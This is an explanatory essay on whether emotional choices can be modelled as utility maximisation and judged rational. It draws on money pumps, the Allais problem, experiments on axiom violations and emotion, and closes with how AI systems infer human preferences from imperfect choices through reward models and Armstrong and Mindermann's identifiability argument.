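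An experiment by Dan Ariely and Loewenstein suggests that a visceral state can change what people intend to do without changing what they believe. As Rick and Loewenstein describe it, men answered questions, some of them while sexually aroused. The aroused men were less likely to say they would use a condom, but no less likely to agree that a woman can get pregnant even if the man withdraws. The choices were hypothetical, and it isn't obvious which group was mistaken. If the calm men would also be aroused when actually deciding, the aroused men may have better predicted what they would do.

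A changing set of weights can also serve a goal that never changes. Liu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Emotional Preferences as Goal-Priority Regulation*, built an artificial agent along these lines. They first trained a controller to act well under any fixed set of weights on its goals, which in their simulated worlds were achievement, energy and safety. For each possible move, the controller calculates

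w₁ × (expected achievement) + w₂ × (expected energy) + w₃ × (expected safety)

and makes the move with the highest total. They then froze the controller and trained a second network to set the weights from the agent's current situation. This network received a reward of 1 for each step the agent survived and nothing for collecting energy or achievements as such. Nobody programmed a rule such as "when energy is low, look for energy".

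The network learned to switch priorities, for instance from energy to achievement once energy could no longer be replenished. The agent did better than agents with fixed weights or with handwritten rules for changing them. Liu and colleagues call the learned weights "emotional preferences", but note that they don't claim to have produced feelings or a full model of emotion. Someone who watched this agent's moves without knowing its energy level might think it kept changing its mind, although every change served survival.

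The experiment provides little evidence about whether human emotions work this way, because an agent trained to survive without adjustable weights would also look for energy when it ran low. According to Liu and colleagues' analysis, adjusting the weights can at best match the ideal strategy, and it falls short when the frozen controller can't produce the behaviour that strategy requires. The experiment does establish that shifting priorities can be consistent with optimisation. Whether this is true of a person depends on whether her shifting priorities serve something she wants throughout.

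If a feeling changes the weights, it should affect many choices at once. A hungry shopper should be willing to pay more for bread, queue longer for it and miss a bus for it, and should go back to normal after eating. Regret doesn't require such a change of state, and matters only when another option might have turned out better. Rick and Loewenstein note that a sufficiently strong emotion can prevent deliberation altogether, and a change in weights can't describe that case because the person isn't weighing anything.

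### Feelings as running estimates

Someone halfway through a long task can't wait for the result before deciding whether to carry on. Reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which systems learn from rewards, deals with this problem by means of a value function, an estimate of how well things will go from here. For a situation s,

V(s) = the average value of r₁ + γ × r₂ + γ² × r₃ + …

Here r₁, r₂ and so on are the rewards still to come, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. If γ is 0.9, a reward of 10 at the third step adds 8.1.

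The system improves the estimate by checking it against what happens next. If it receives a reward r and moves to a new situation s′, the error is

r + γ × V(s′) − V(s).

In chess, if the only reward is 1 for winning and γ is 1, then V is the player's chance of winning. A blunder that loses a piece and reduces that chance from 60% to 35% produces an error of −0.25, so a learner can lower its rating of the move immediately, without finishing the game.

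The chess example comes from Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and later of Safe Superintelligence. In Dwarkesh Patel's November 2025 interview *Ilya Sutskever*, he recalled reading about a man who had lost his emotions to brain damage. The man took hours to choose his socks, which sounds a lot like Elliot. Sutskever suggested that the human value function may be "modulated by emotions in some important way that's hardcoded by evolution". By contrast, in the simplest kind of reinforcement learning, an AI system may take hundreds of thousands of steps before its answer is graded, and it learns nothing until then. He also argued that emotions are useful in so many situations because they are fairly simple, although hunger, if it counts as an emotion, guides people badly when food is plentiful.

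The case that inspired this attractive suggestion doesn't support it very well. Patients like Elliot still have emotions, and their injuries affect more than emotion. Sutskever also told Patel that a system can do anything without a value function that it can do with one, only more slowly. If feelings merely speed up learning, losing them in middle age should make someone slow to learn new things, but not unable to choose between restaurants he already knows.

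Elliot's indecision fits Sutskever's idea only if human feelings work like estimates that people consult when they choose, not just when they learn. Liu and colleagues' agent uses estimates in both ways. Its controller compares them every time it picks a move, so it could not choose without them. The network that sets the agent's weights uses a separate estimate during training and could run without it afterwards.

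Another objection is that a value function produces a single number. *On Dwarkesh Patel's Second Interview With Ilya Sutskever*, a commentary on the website LessWrong, accepts the comparison but argues that emotions carry more information than that and can point to things a person has missed. Fear and disappointment might lower the estimate by the same amount, but only fear makes people look for a threat. The commentary adds that an agent with enough awareness of its circumstances wouldn't need emotions except to signal them to others. People who rely on their feelings for information would still struggle without them.

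*Functionalist Emotion Modeling in Biomimetic Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, 2025) proposes a speculative model with two utility functions. An inborn one reacts to things like sweetness and pain, and a learned one predicts those reactions. In this model, craving predicts the reward of savouring, and fear predicts pain. A craving fades if the reward repeatedly fails to arrive. Fear can't safely work the same way, because someone who avoids a danger never feels the pain that would confirm it. Wang therefore proposes that painful experiences leave a stronger, longer-lasting mark. This would explain why a fear can outlast its usefulness, but Wang has not tested the model on people.

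In a related account, much of what people attribute to emotion is Pavlovian control. Animals tend to approach whatever predicts something good and to freeze or withdraw from whatever predicts something bad, whether or not this helps. Neuroscientists who take this view think these tendencies mostly make good computational sense, since walking towards food is usually the way to get it. Their account differs from the value-function idea when the usual response backfires. Suppose a hungry animal can get food only by walking away from it. If the animal chooses actions by their estimated value, it should learn to walk away. If Pavlovian control dominates, it will keep walking towards the food and go hungry.

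A value function is part of optimisation even when its estimates are wrong, because experience corrects them. A Pavlovian response isn't optimisation by the individual at the time, although natural selection may have favoured it because it worked on average. Both should adjust to new information more slowly than the weights in a utility function do. A full stomach should reduce the weight on food at once. But a feeling that reflects past experience should lag behind the facts, so someone who learns that a dog is harmless still flinches from it until she has met it a few times.

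### Feelings as interruptions

A person absorbed in a calculation may not notice that the kitchen is on fire. Herbert Simon, a pioneer of both AI and the study of decision-making, based a theory of emotion on this problem in *Motivational and Emotional Controls of Cognition* (1967). He assumed that people can attend to only a few things at a time, so they mostly pursue their goals one at a time. Instead of searching for the best possible option, they stop when they find one that is good enough, such as a chess move that wins at least a pawn, or when they run out of time or ideas. Simon called accepting a good enough option "satisficing".

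A mind that handles its goals in turn can often leave hunger until the end of a meeting, but it has to respond at once to a car coming round the corner. Simon concluded that such a mind needs a process that keeps watch more or less continuously and can set aside the current task when something urgent happens. He identified three kinds of trigger: events in the environment, such as a loud noise; bodily needs, such as running short of food; and associations in memory, such as a thought that brings on anxiety. He took this interruption to be emotion, or at least a large part of it, though he allowed that the theory probably doesn't cover the feelings that music can produce.

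Simon stressed that interruptions usually help. A trained soldier who hears approaching aircraft stops what he is doing and begins a long, well-organised series of actions. Interruptions become harmful when the trigger is so persistent that it keeps interrupting the response as well. Oatley and Johnson-Laird (1987) developed the idea into a theory in which emotions arise from interruptions and conflicts among a person's goals.

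An interrupt doesn't maximise anything when it fires, because the person doesn't compare the value of carrying on with the value of stopping. Optimisation could still explain where its threshold lies. Suppose that breaking off a conversation loses 1 unit of utility and ignoring a real danger loses 1,000. Breaking off is then the better choice whenever the chance of danger exceeds one in a thousand. A well-adjusted interrupt would fire mostly when there was no danger, and an observer who saw only a few of these false alarms might wrongly call the person irrational.

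Simon's theory predicts that practice reduces emotion. A novice cyclist who tries to talk while riding keeps breaking off to look at the road, but with experience she can do both, and the signs of emotion fade as the interruptions become rarer. An experienced salesman likewise finds customers less stressful once he can predict their reactions. Simon expected emotion to depend more on whether an event is sudden, intense and unfamiliar than on the size of the risk. If fear reflected only the size of the risk, it should stay the same as long as the risk did. He also argued that someone with a strong drive should be harder to interrupt.

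Practice alone can't show whether emotion can be written into a utility function, because a skilled cyclist also falls off less, so her estimate of the danger should drop too. A better test would hold the danger constant and vary only how much warning the person gets. An interrupt should have its greatest effect when the threat is unexpected, and should disrupt her activity before she has compared any options. Anticipated regret should have more effect when she has warning, since it takes time to imagine how she will feel about a choice.

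### The emptiness objection

We can describe any of these people as maximising utility by assigning a utility of 1 to whatever the person does in each situation and 0 to everything she could have done instead. Because this description fits every possible behaviour, even that of someone who decides everything by tossing a coin, it doesn't explain why people act as they do.

Redescribing outcomes has the same effect, though less obviously. In the regret cycle, A chosen over B might count as a different option from A chosen over C, because the person gives up B in one case and C in the other. There are then six options instead of three, and each appears in only one choice, so the person's choices could not violate transitivity.

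Rick and Loewenstein describe a study in which people would pay slightly more for flight insurance that covered death from terrorism than for insurance that covered death from any cause. The second policy also covers terrorism, so it pays at least as much whatever happens. A defender of optimisation could reply that the buyers also wanted peace of mind, and that the word "terrorism" made the narrower policy more comforting. That may well be true, but if the only evidence for the comfort is the price people would pay, the explanation only restates the finding.

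The claim that people maximise something becomes testable when theorists restrict it. They can fix the list of outcomes before seeing any choices, and require the same utility function to predict new choices. They can include a feeling in the function only if there is evidence of it besides the choice it is meant to explain, such as what people report or how much they sweat. If the weights on goals vary, they should vary with something an observer can check. For example, Simon suggested that a drive might grow with the hours since the person last ate or drank, and interrupt other activities once it passed a threshold.

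Regret theory does well by this standard if Q has to be the same in every comparison. The three pairs in the cycle all involve the same differences in utility, −1, −1 and 2, so whatever Q is, someone who strictly prefers A to B must also prefer B to C and C to A. There are eight ways to answer the three questions, and the theory allows only the two circular ones, one in each direction. Random answers would produce one of those two a quarter of the time. For the theory to hold, circles must be more common than that, and the assumption that large regrets count for more also requires most of them to run from A to B to C.

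The woman who is thinking of driving to her brother's wedding could be tested in a similar way. Suppose someone offers her, as she is about to book, a reliable sedative for the day of the flight. If she is avoiding the terror she expects to feel in the air, the offer should be enough to make her fly. If the dread she feels now moves her, the offer should have little effect unless it calms her immediately, and a sedative taken before booking should have more. If neither makes any difference, fear was probably not the reason, and adding a term for it to her utility function would only restate that she drove.

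## Whether emotional judgment is irrational

Suppose a sedative would have put the woman on the plane to her brother's wedding, so that fear was clearly the reason she drove. Her decision could still have been rational. The argument that it wasn't has a simple form:

1. Rational preferences are coherent.
2. Emotion makes preferences incoherent.
3. So emotional judgment is irrational.

### The money pump

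The usual argument that rational preferences are coherent is that people with incoherent preferences will pay for nothing. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, retells an example from 1955 in which an academic has an offer of a full professorship at $5,000 a year. She prefers an assistant professorship at $6,000 because it pays much more. She prefers an associate professorship at $5,500 to that, because it carries more prestige for only slightly less money. For the same reason, she prefers the full professorship to the associate one. The dean charges her $20 for each swap. After three swaps she is back to her original offer and has lost $60, and the dean can repeat the cycle.

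Her preferences are circular because she follows a fairly sensible rule of choosing the more prestigious option unless the difference in pay is large. Strong feeling didn't cause the circularity.

She can also escape by thinking ahead. If she doesn't know what the dean will offer next, her loss proves little, because anyone can lose money to someone better informed. If she does know, she can reason backwards. She knows that once she held the associate contract, she would pay to get the full professorship back. So when she holds the assistant contract, she is choosing between keeping it and ending up where she began, $60 poorer. She therefore keeps it, having reasonably paid $20 for a job she prefers to her original one.

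Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020), in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, designed a money pump that works even on people who think ahead. In the academic's case, the dean would first offer to let her keep the full professorship for $20 and end the meeting. If she refused, he would offer to swap it for the associate post at no charge, and if she refused again, for the assistant post. She knows she would accept the third offer. At the second, she would therefore be choosing between the associate and assistant posts, and would take the associate post. The first offer is then a choice between the full professorship less $20 and the associate post, so she pays the $20. She could have kept the full professorship without paying by refusing all three offers.

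An older money pump of this kind assumed that she would still trust her own good sense after making a foolish move. This one doesn't need that assumption, because each choice that the reasoning recommends ends the meeting. It can also extract just over $1 million from her if each of her preferences holds despite a one-cent price difference and the list of offers, starting with the most expensive, is long enough.

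### Reasonable attitudes to risk

Circular preferences are easier to condemn than the Allais answers. Someone who gives the Allais answers takes a certain $1 million over a slightly risky chance of more, but prefers a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. The philosopher Lara Buchak defended these answers in her 2013 book *Risk and Rationality*, and Briggs (2015) explains her theory in a review of the same title.

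In expected utility theory, a 10% chance of a prize adds the same amount to a gamble whatever the other possible results are. Buchak thinks a rational person may also care about the gamble as a whole, including how bad its worst result is. To apply her theory, put the results in order from worst to best. Start with the utility of the worst, then add each improvement, weighted by a function r of the probability of doing at least that well:

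REU = u(x₁) + r(P₂) × [u(x₂) − u(x₁)] + … + r(Pₙ) × [u(xₙ) − u(xₙ₋₁)]

REU stands for risk-weighted expected utility. If r(p) = p, the result is ordinary expected utility. A cautious person might have r(p) = p², so that a 10% chance of an improvement counts as only 1%. Let the utilities of nothing, $1 million and $5 million be 0, 1 and 2. She then values the Allais options as follows:

- $1 million for certain: 1
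- 89% chance of $1 million, 10% chance of $5 million, 1% chance of nothing: 0.99² × 1 + 0.10² × 1 = 0.9901
- 11% chance of $1 million: 0.11² × 1 = 0.0121
- 10% chance of $5 million: 0.10² × 2 = 0.02

She gives the usual Allais answers. With the same utilities, someone who maximised expected utility would take the chance of $5 million both times.

The function r resembles the probability weights in prospect theory, but Buchak doesn't treat it as an error. The cautious person knows the odds exactly but gives more weight to a gamble's worse outcomes. Buchak's theory can't defend the academic's circular preferences, though, because it gives each option a single score, which rules out such preferences.

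Gustafsson argues that a money pump can also exploit people who give the Allais answers. Suppose a woman has a 10% chance of winning $5 million, with tickets 2 to 11 out of 100. If the draw falls anywhere from 1 to 11, she may swap this gamble for a certain $1 million before she learns the exact number. Suppose she knows she would swap. She then effectively holds an 11% chance of $1 million, which she likes less than the 10% chance of $5 million. She will therefore pay, say, $100 to cancel her right to swap, although she could keep the same gamble for free by not swapping. The cautious person in the calculation above would not swap, since she values the remaining gamble at 1.65 and the certain million at 1. Gustafsson has a longer pump for people like her.

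Buchak has two replies. The first is that someone who makes a plan and sticks to it can't be exploited, because she keeps her right to swap and doesn't use it. This works, but it requires her to turn down a guaranteed million when she would rather have it. The second reply is for people who can't bind themselves to a plan. If the woman knows she will swap, she could never have kept the right without using it, so she hasn't wasted her $100. But the academic could say the same thing, because she can't count on herself to refuse all three of the dean's offers either. So either this reply also excuses circular preferences, or money pumps prove less than their designers think.

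### Do people disown their violations?

When Allais put a problem of this kind to Savage in 1952, Savage gave answers that broke his own axiom. He later changed his mind and wrote that he had "corrected an error". If most people reacted as he did, that would be some evidence that the axiom states a standard they already accept.

In 1974, Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky gave 29 people an Allais problem with imaginary prizes, then showed each person an argument against their answers. Those who had broken the independence axiom read a case for obeying it, and those who had obeyed it read Allais's case for breaking it. Many of those who had broken the axiom kept their answers, and breaking it remained the most common pattern. Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026), in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, report that Humphrey and Kruse have since confirmed this result by modern experimental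 standards.

In *When Choices Are Mistakes*, Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) seemed to find the opposite. They first asked 110 people, mostly students, which general rules they wanted applied to their choices. Coloured circles stood for lotteries that the participants hadn't yet seen, and any rule they accepted would determine choices for them, with real money at stake. The participants then chose between lotteries that people had made mistakes with in earlier experiments. Finally, they saw each rule they had accepted beside any choices that conflicted with it, and could change the choices, drop the rule, do both or do nothing.

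Across six rules, people changed their choices to fit the rule in 47% of conflicts, dropped the rule in 13%, and left 37% unchanged. But the figures for independence alone are much less favourable to Savage. For comparison, Nielsen and Rehbeck also offered a deliberately silly rule that reverses a person's preference whenever the same chance of something else is mixed into both options. They repeated this part of the experiment online with 500 people. The table gives the percentage of conflicts with each outcome.

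| What people did | Independence, laboratory | Silly rule, laboratory | Independence, online | Silly rule, online |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changed their choices to fit | 34 | 24 | 31 | 31 |
| Dropped the rule | 16 | 28 | 24 | 22 |
| Left the conflict | 47 | 38 | 40 | 41 |
| Something else | 3 | 10 | 5 | 6 |

Far more people accepted independence than the silly rule at first (75% versus 25% online). But online participants who had accepted a rule were as willing to change their choices to fit the silly rule as to fit independence. Their revisions are therefore weak evidence that independence in particular appeals to people. More reflective people did not favor independence over their own choices either. Among those who scored above average on a test of cognitive reflection, 30% gave up independence and 27% changed their choices, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

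Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026), in *Reconsidering mistakes*, reanalysed the data and concluded that people saw their violations as mistakes for only two of the six rules. One was transitivity. The other, the only one they tested again (on 451 new participants), was the rule that adding a third option shouldn't change which of the first two a person prefers. They found no evidence that people regard breaking independence as a mistake, though they suggest that some may not recognise a violation of so demanding a rule even when looking at one.

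Herweg and colleagues changed the design. They removed the silly rules, which may have made the serious ones look better than they were, and let everyone reconsider, including people who had never accepted the rule. They also used lotteries that give people a visible reason to break a rule, usually the avoidance of regret. This was one of them:

| | 18% chance | 20% chance | 42% chance | 20% chance |
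|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery 1 | €0 | €30 | €9 | €0 |
| Lottery 2 | €9 | €9 | €0 | €30 |

Both lotteries offer a 20% chance of €30, but lottery 1 has a higher chance of €9 (42% against 38%), so it is the better gamble. Its drawback is the outcome in the last column, where someone who picked it gets nothing and sees that she has missed €30. In an earlier experiment with smaller sums, 42% of 90 people picked the worse lottery.

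People stood by nearly 70% of the violations that Herweg and colleagues could classify clearly. Deliberate violations outnumbered mistakes for every rule except the one that forbids choosing lottery 2, where the difference was not clear. The result for transitivity conflicts with the conclusion of Bayle and colleagues, and the choice of lotteries may explain why. Regret can produce circular preferences, and people who can see what they would regret have a reason to keep them.

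Slovic and Tversky's method is good at showing whether an argument about a particular problem persuades people, but someone who keeps her answer may not have understood the argument. Nielsen and Rehbeck's method can show whether people like a rule in the abstract, before they can see what they would give up by following it. Neither method can show that a rule is correct, since people can be wrong about what rationality requires. Neither study measured participants' emotions.

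### Whether emotion causes incoherence

Some evidence supports the claim that emotion makes people incoherent. Pham, in *Emotion and Rationality*, reviews experiments in which anxious people made more errors in reasoning and picked an option before they had looked at all of them. But he also describes 1988 work by Klaus Fiedler in which people in a good mood had more circular preferences and people in a sad mood had fewer. If that is right, a feeling's effect on coherence has little to do with how pleasant it is. Pham adds that only mild sadness seems to help, since severe depression interferes with reasoning.

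Losing some emotional capacity doesn't reliably make choices more consistent. Patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex (vmPFC) contradict themselves slightly more often than healthy people when comparing ordinary things. *Emotions and decisions* (Volz and Hertwig, 2016) collects contrary evidence. In one experiment, healthy people preferred Pepsi to Coke in a blind tasting but switched to Coke when they could see the labels, while patients with vmPFC damage preferred Pepsi both times. In another experiment, autistic people were less influenced than others by whether an option was described in terms of a gain or a loss.

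The cola result is weaker evidence than it looks. People can enjoy drinking a brand they grew up with, and an unmarked cup doesn't give them that pleasure, so healthy people may have been choosing between different things in the two tastings. Their switch would then be coherent, and the patients would have been consistent because they didn't care about brands.

So emotion sometimes makes preferences less coherent and sometimes more. The argument against emotional judgment depends on the claim that emotion generally makes them less coherent, which the evidence doesn't support. The argument also depends on coherence being the only test of a judgment, but philosophers and psychologists have proposed at least three others.

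### Whether the emotion fits

In his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), David Hume denied that a passion could be contrary to reason. He held that reason deals with what is true or false, and that a passion doesn't represent anything as true. He wrote that it is not contrary to reason to prefer "the destruction of the whole world to the scratching of my finger". He allowed only that a passion can rest on a false belief, as when someone fears a burglar who isn't there, or can lead a person to choose means that won't work, and he thought that even in these cases the fault lies in the belief.

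Ronald de Sousa replied in *The Rationality of Emotion* (1987) that each type of emotion has its own standard of success. Fear is a response to danger, so it is appropriate when its object is dangerous. People learn these standards from typical situations, many of them in childhood. His view can explain why fear is inappropriate in a passenger who sincerely believes that her flight is safe but is still terrified. Her case is awkward for Hume because she has no false belief to correct.

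In 2000 Justin D'Arms and Daniel Jacobson called this kind of success fittingness and distinguished it from whether it is good to feel the emotion. Someone who laughs at a cruel joke may be behaving badly, but the joke can still be funny. They call it a "moralistic fallacy" to conclude that the joke isn't funny because it is wrong to laugh. They also distinguished an emotion's shape from its size. Envy has the wrong shape if the neighbour's car is no better than one's own, and the wrong size if the car is slightly better and the envy lasts for years.

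A follower of Hume can agree that some fears are unfitting and still say that they break no rule of reason, because calling a fear "unfitting" means only that the thing feared isn't dangerous. A fitting emotion also doesn't settle what to do, since it may be sensible to have an operation even when fear of it is fitting.

### Whether the emotion serves the person

Gerd Gigerenzer, a psychologist who studies rules of thumb, judges a way of deciding by how well it works in the environment where people use it. He calls this "ecological rationality". A rule that ignores most of the information can do better than a careful calculation when the information is unreliable, but it can fail in a different environment. Volz and Hertwig apply this idea to emotions and conclude that an emotion is not rational or irrational in itself.

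Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths set a more formal standard in *Resource-Rational Analysis* (2020). They count the cost of thinking:

value of a method = expected utility of the choices it produces − cost of the time and computation it uses.

Say a man is choosing between two hotels, and the better one is worth $40 more to him. If he goes with his gut, he picks the better one 80% of the time, so that choice is worth 0.8 × $40 = $32 on average. Half an hour of reading reviews would raise his success rate to 95%, but he values the half hour at $10, so reading is worth 0.95 × $40 − $10 = $28. He should go with his gut. If the better hotel were worth $400 more, he should read the reviews, because reading would be worth $370 and going with his gut $320.

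Under this standard, a theorist can make almost any blunder look sensible by assuming that avoiding it would have taken too much effort. That assumption therefore needs independent evidence, and so does any term for fear that a theorist adds to a utility function.

### Emotion as a commitment

In *Passions Within Reason* (1988), the economist Robert Frank argued that some emotions benefit people because they override calculation. In his example, Smith covets Jones's $200 briefcase. If Smith steals it, Jones can recover it by going to court, but the day in court will cost him $300 in earnings. If Jones considers only the money, he will let the briefcase go, and Smith, knowing this, will steal it. But if Smith expects Jones to fly into a rage and sue anyway, he will probably leave the briefcase alone.

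If Smith would certainly rob a calm Jones, the calm Jones loses $200. An angry Jones loses $300 whenever someone robs him, so his temper saves him money on average if it deters more than one theft in three. But a temper deters only thieves who know about it, and they would soon stop believing in it if anyone could easily fake one. Frank's argument therefore requires emotions to be visible and hard to fake, and he pointed to blushing and to facial expressions that people can't easily produce at will.

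### Four cases

The standards can give different verdicts on the same decision.

| Decision | Coherent? | Does the emotion fit? | Does it serve the person? | Does it secure a commitment? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving instead of flying after September 2001 | It can be | The danger was real, but the fear was too large | Perhaps for a few days | No |
| Marking down a loan applicant in a bad mood | Not from one day to the next | No | No, though others pay most of the cost | No |
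| Refusing to sell a house out of grief | It can be | Yes | For a while | Perhaps |
| Paying to punish a cheat out of anger | It can be | Yes, if he cheated | Often not on this occasion | Yes, if others expect it |

Michael Sivak and Michael Flannagan calculated in 2003 that driving the length of a typical domestic flight in the United States was about 65 times as risky as flying it. Gigerenzer estimated in 2006 that some 1,500 Americans died in the year after the September 11 attacks because they drove to avoid flying. Jenny Su and colleagues disputed this in 2009. They found little sign of extra driving across the country and traced the rise in deaths to the Northeast, where stress may have made people drive worse. Whatever the death toll, someone who consistently preferred driving did not violate the axioms of rational choice. Gigerenzer suggests that people especially fear events that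 kill many at once because such losses could destroy a small band of early humans. Even if the fear evolved for that reason, it can be a poor guide to choosing between driving and flying. Avoiding planes was easier to defend in the first days after the attacks, when nobody knew whether more were coming and waiting did little harm.

The loan decision is the hardest to defend. Suppose an officer approves applications that score at least 60, and a bad mood on Tuesday makes him score them four points too low. He will reject an applicant who deserves 62 that day and approve one who deserves 60 on Wednesday, when his mood has passed. Kristle Cortés, Ran Duchin and Denis Sosyura found something like this in 2016, when they linked American lenders' approvals to the local weather. Approvals rose on sunny days and fell on overcast ones, and the effect was stronger where officers had more discretion.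 The evidence that weather affects judgment is mixed, however. Pham cites a well-known 1983 experiment in which people said they were more satisfied with their lives on sunny days, but Richard Lucas and Nicole Lawless found no reliable link in 2013 in data on more than a million Americans. The officer can't easily excuse his mistake as a way to save effort, since he could usually correct for his mood just by noticing its source. But he may lose nothing by the mistake, so if we judge an emotion only by whether it serves the person who has it, we will miss the harm to the applicant.

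Grief is different because it fits the facts. A widow who can't bear to sell the family home has lost what she thinks she has lost. If the house costs her $1,500 a month more than a flat would, waiting a year costs $18,000. Suppose that if she sold now and regretted it, she would pay $90,000 to undo the sale. Waiting is then worth the money if there is more than a 20% chance that she would regret selling and a year is long enough for her to find out. Ten years later she has little left to learn about whether she would regret it, so the same refusal is much harder to justify on these grounds, though the grief may be as fitting as ever. Frank saw love as a commitment too, since a partner who stays only while it benefits them is not worth much. Grief might come with the ability to love in that way, but that gives her no reason to keep this particular house.

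The standards of rationality disagree most about anger at a cheat. In 2002 Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter had people pay into a common pot that benefited the whole group, and let them spend 1 unit of their own money to take 3 from anyone who held back. Many did so, although the groups changed every round and nobody met the same person twice. Contributions rose, but the punishers lost money, and the benefit went to whoever was grouped with the punished players next. This is closer to what Pham calls ecological rationality than to Frank's case, in which Jones's reputation protects Jones. Pham uses the term more broadly than Gigerenzer does, to include acts that serve society or morality at the person's own expense, such as tackling an armed mugger to save a stranger.

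Even in Frank's case, a problem arises if Smith steals the briefcase anyway, because going to court then leaves Jones $100 worse off than letting the matter drop. Jones is in the same position as Buchak's planner, who must turn down a million dollars she would now rather have, except that his temper makes him stick to the plan. The philosopher David Gauthier argued that if it was rational for Jones to become a man who sues, it is rational for him to sue. Derek Parfit thought that it can be rational to make oneself act irrationally, but that the act itself is still irrational.

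## Inferring what people want from imperfect choices

An AI system that learns from people's choices needs a way to interpret the bad ones. If it assumes every choice reflects what the person wants, it will treat the weather's effect on a loan officer's decisions as part of the officer's standards. It may also miss things people care about if it ignores every choice that looks emotional. Most developers assume that people usually pick what they value more and otherwise make random mistakes.

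### The usual model of choice

For two options, A and B, the standard formula is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β × (U_A − U_B))).

U_A and U_B are the person's utilities for the two options. The rationality parameter, β, measures how reliably she picks the one she values more. If β is 0, she picks either option with equal probability, and as β grows she comes closer to always picking the better one. In between, she makes more mistakes when the options are close in value. Mistakes that follow this same logistic model can make consistent people look as if they violate the independence axiom.

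When β is 1, the formula is the Bradley–Terry model, proposed in 1952. With more than two options, the chance of picking each one is proportional to exp(β × its utility). AI researchers call someone who chooses this way "Boltzmann-rational".

Suppose people choose A over B 75% of the time. The odds are 3 to 1, and the natural logarithm of 3 is 1.10, so β × (U_A − U_B) must equal 1.10. A β of 1 with a utility gap of 1.10 fits, but so does a β of 2 with a gap of 0.55. We can't tell from these choices whether people are careless with a strong preference or careful with a mild one. The ambiguity is harmless if β never varies, since utilities have no natural unit, but it matters if people are more careless on some occasions than on others.

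If the same people choose A only 60% of the time when they are tired, either β has fallen from 1 to 0.37 or the gap has shrunk from 1.10 to 0.41. But suppose they choose A only 40% of the time when they are upset. Now β × (U_A − U_B) must equal −0.41, and no positive β can turn a preference for A into a majority for B. The modeller might say that their values have changed, so that B is worth 0.41 more to them when they are upset. Or she might keep their values fixed and add a term, b, for the push that the feeling gives:

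P(A over B when upset) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(β × (U_A − U_B) + b))).

With a β of 1, a gap of 1.10 and a b of −1.50, this also gives 40%. The two accounts predict the same choices, but a system meant to help these people while they were upset would give them B under the first account and A under the second.

### Fitting a reward model

Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, describe how developers usually turn such choices into a reward model. They show people pairs of responses to the same prompt and record which one each person prefers. The reward model gives every response a score, and training adjusts the scores to minimise the average of

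−log(1 / (1 + exp(−(score of preferred response − score of rejected response)))).

If 75 of 100 raters prefer response A, equal scores give an average loss of 0.69. A gap of 1.10 in A's favour lowers the loss to 0.56, the minimum. A gap of 3 raises it to 0.80, because the scoring model then underestimates how often raters choose B. Developers then train the language model to write responses that score highly, with a penalty for straying too far from its earlier writing.

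This procedure does not account separately for a rater's mood. Suppose half the judgments come from calm people, who choose A 75% of the time, and half from upset people, who choose it 40% of the time. Together they choose A 57.5% of the time, which gives a fitted gap of 0.30. That gap describes neither group, and no one could tell from it that mood affected the judgments.

### Separating wants from errors

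Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) showed in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that more data can't solve the problem. They imagined a system that was told what a person would do in every possible situation, and asked whether it could split this behaviour into a reward function, which describes what she wants, and a "planner", which turns her wants into actions and contains all her biases and limitations.

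Take a passenger who boards her plane if she is calm and goes home if she is frightened. At least five explanations fit everything she does:

| Explanation | What she wants | How she chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Pure habit | Nothing | Follows a fixed script: board if calm, go home if frightened |
| Always right | To board when calm and go home when frightened | Does what she wants |
| Always wrong | To go home when calm and board when frightened | Does the opposite of what she wants |
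| Panic | To fly | Does what she wants when calm, but goes home when frightened, whatever she wants |
| Reversed panic | Not to fly | Does the opposite of what she wants when calm, and goes home when frightened, whatever she wants |

Someone who acts from pure habit could also want anything, because her wants don't affect what she does. Any reward function is therefore compatible with any behaviour. Asking the passenger what she wants doesn't solve this problem, because her answer is itself behaviour, and if she always does the opposite of what she wants, she may also say the opposite.

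Most of these explanations seem absurd, and scientists often discard absurd explanations by preferring simple ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measured the simplicity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Their argument that simplicity doesn't help runs as follows:

1. Take the shortest program that produces any wants and planner that fit the person's behaviour. A few more lines of code can apply the planner to the wants and produce the complete list of what she does. The list therefore needs hardly more code than the simplest explanation.
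2. A few more lines can turn the list into "pure habit", "always right" or "always wrong". For "always right", the program gives a reward of 1 to whatever is on the list and 0 to everything else, and has her pick the highest reward.
3. Those three explanations are therefore about as short as any explanation can be.
4. A sensible explanation is probably longer, because it has to specify the strength of each bias. For example, an irrelevant number can change what people will pay for things, and this effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine.
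5. Even if the sensible explanation were the shortest, its reversal would be almost as short, since a program only needs to put a minus sign in front of the wants and another in front of the planner's input.

The argument assumes a reasonable programming language, since someone could design one in which the sensible explanation was a single character. It still holds under the obvious fix of counting a program's running time as well as its length. "Always right" looks slow because the program has to check every available action against the list, but Armstrong and Mindermann describe a shortcut that checks the list only once.

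The claim that sensible explanations are longer is plausible but unproved. The reversal is more troubling because it doesn't rely on that claim. A system that chose explanations by simplicity alone would have almost no reason to conclude that a person wants something rather than its exact opposite.

### Assumptions that restore an answer

To infer what people want, the system needs assumptions about their preferences or their mistakes that can't be learned from behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions. The usual choice model makes one by requiring β to be positive, which rules out the possibility that people systematically choose what they value less.

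Two assumptions are enough to single out "panic" as the explanation of the passenger's behaviour. The first is that when she is calm, she does what she wants, and does it because she wants it. This leaves only "always right" and "panic". The second is that her wants stay the same when she is frightened, which rules out "always right". But someone who thinks fear can reveal what a person cares about would reject the second assumption, and nothing the passenger does could prove them wrong.

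People judge one another's wants and mistakes all the time, and their judgments often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer from this that people share some normative assumptions, which an AI system could perhaps use. They also note that people disagree about some cases, such as which answers to the Allais problem are rational.

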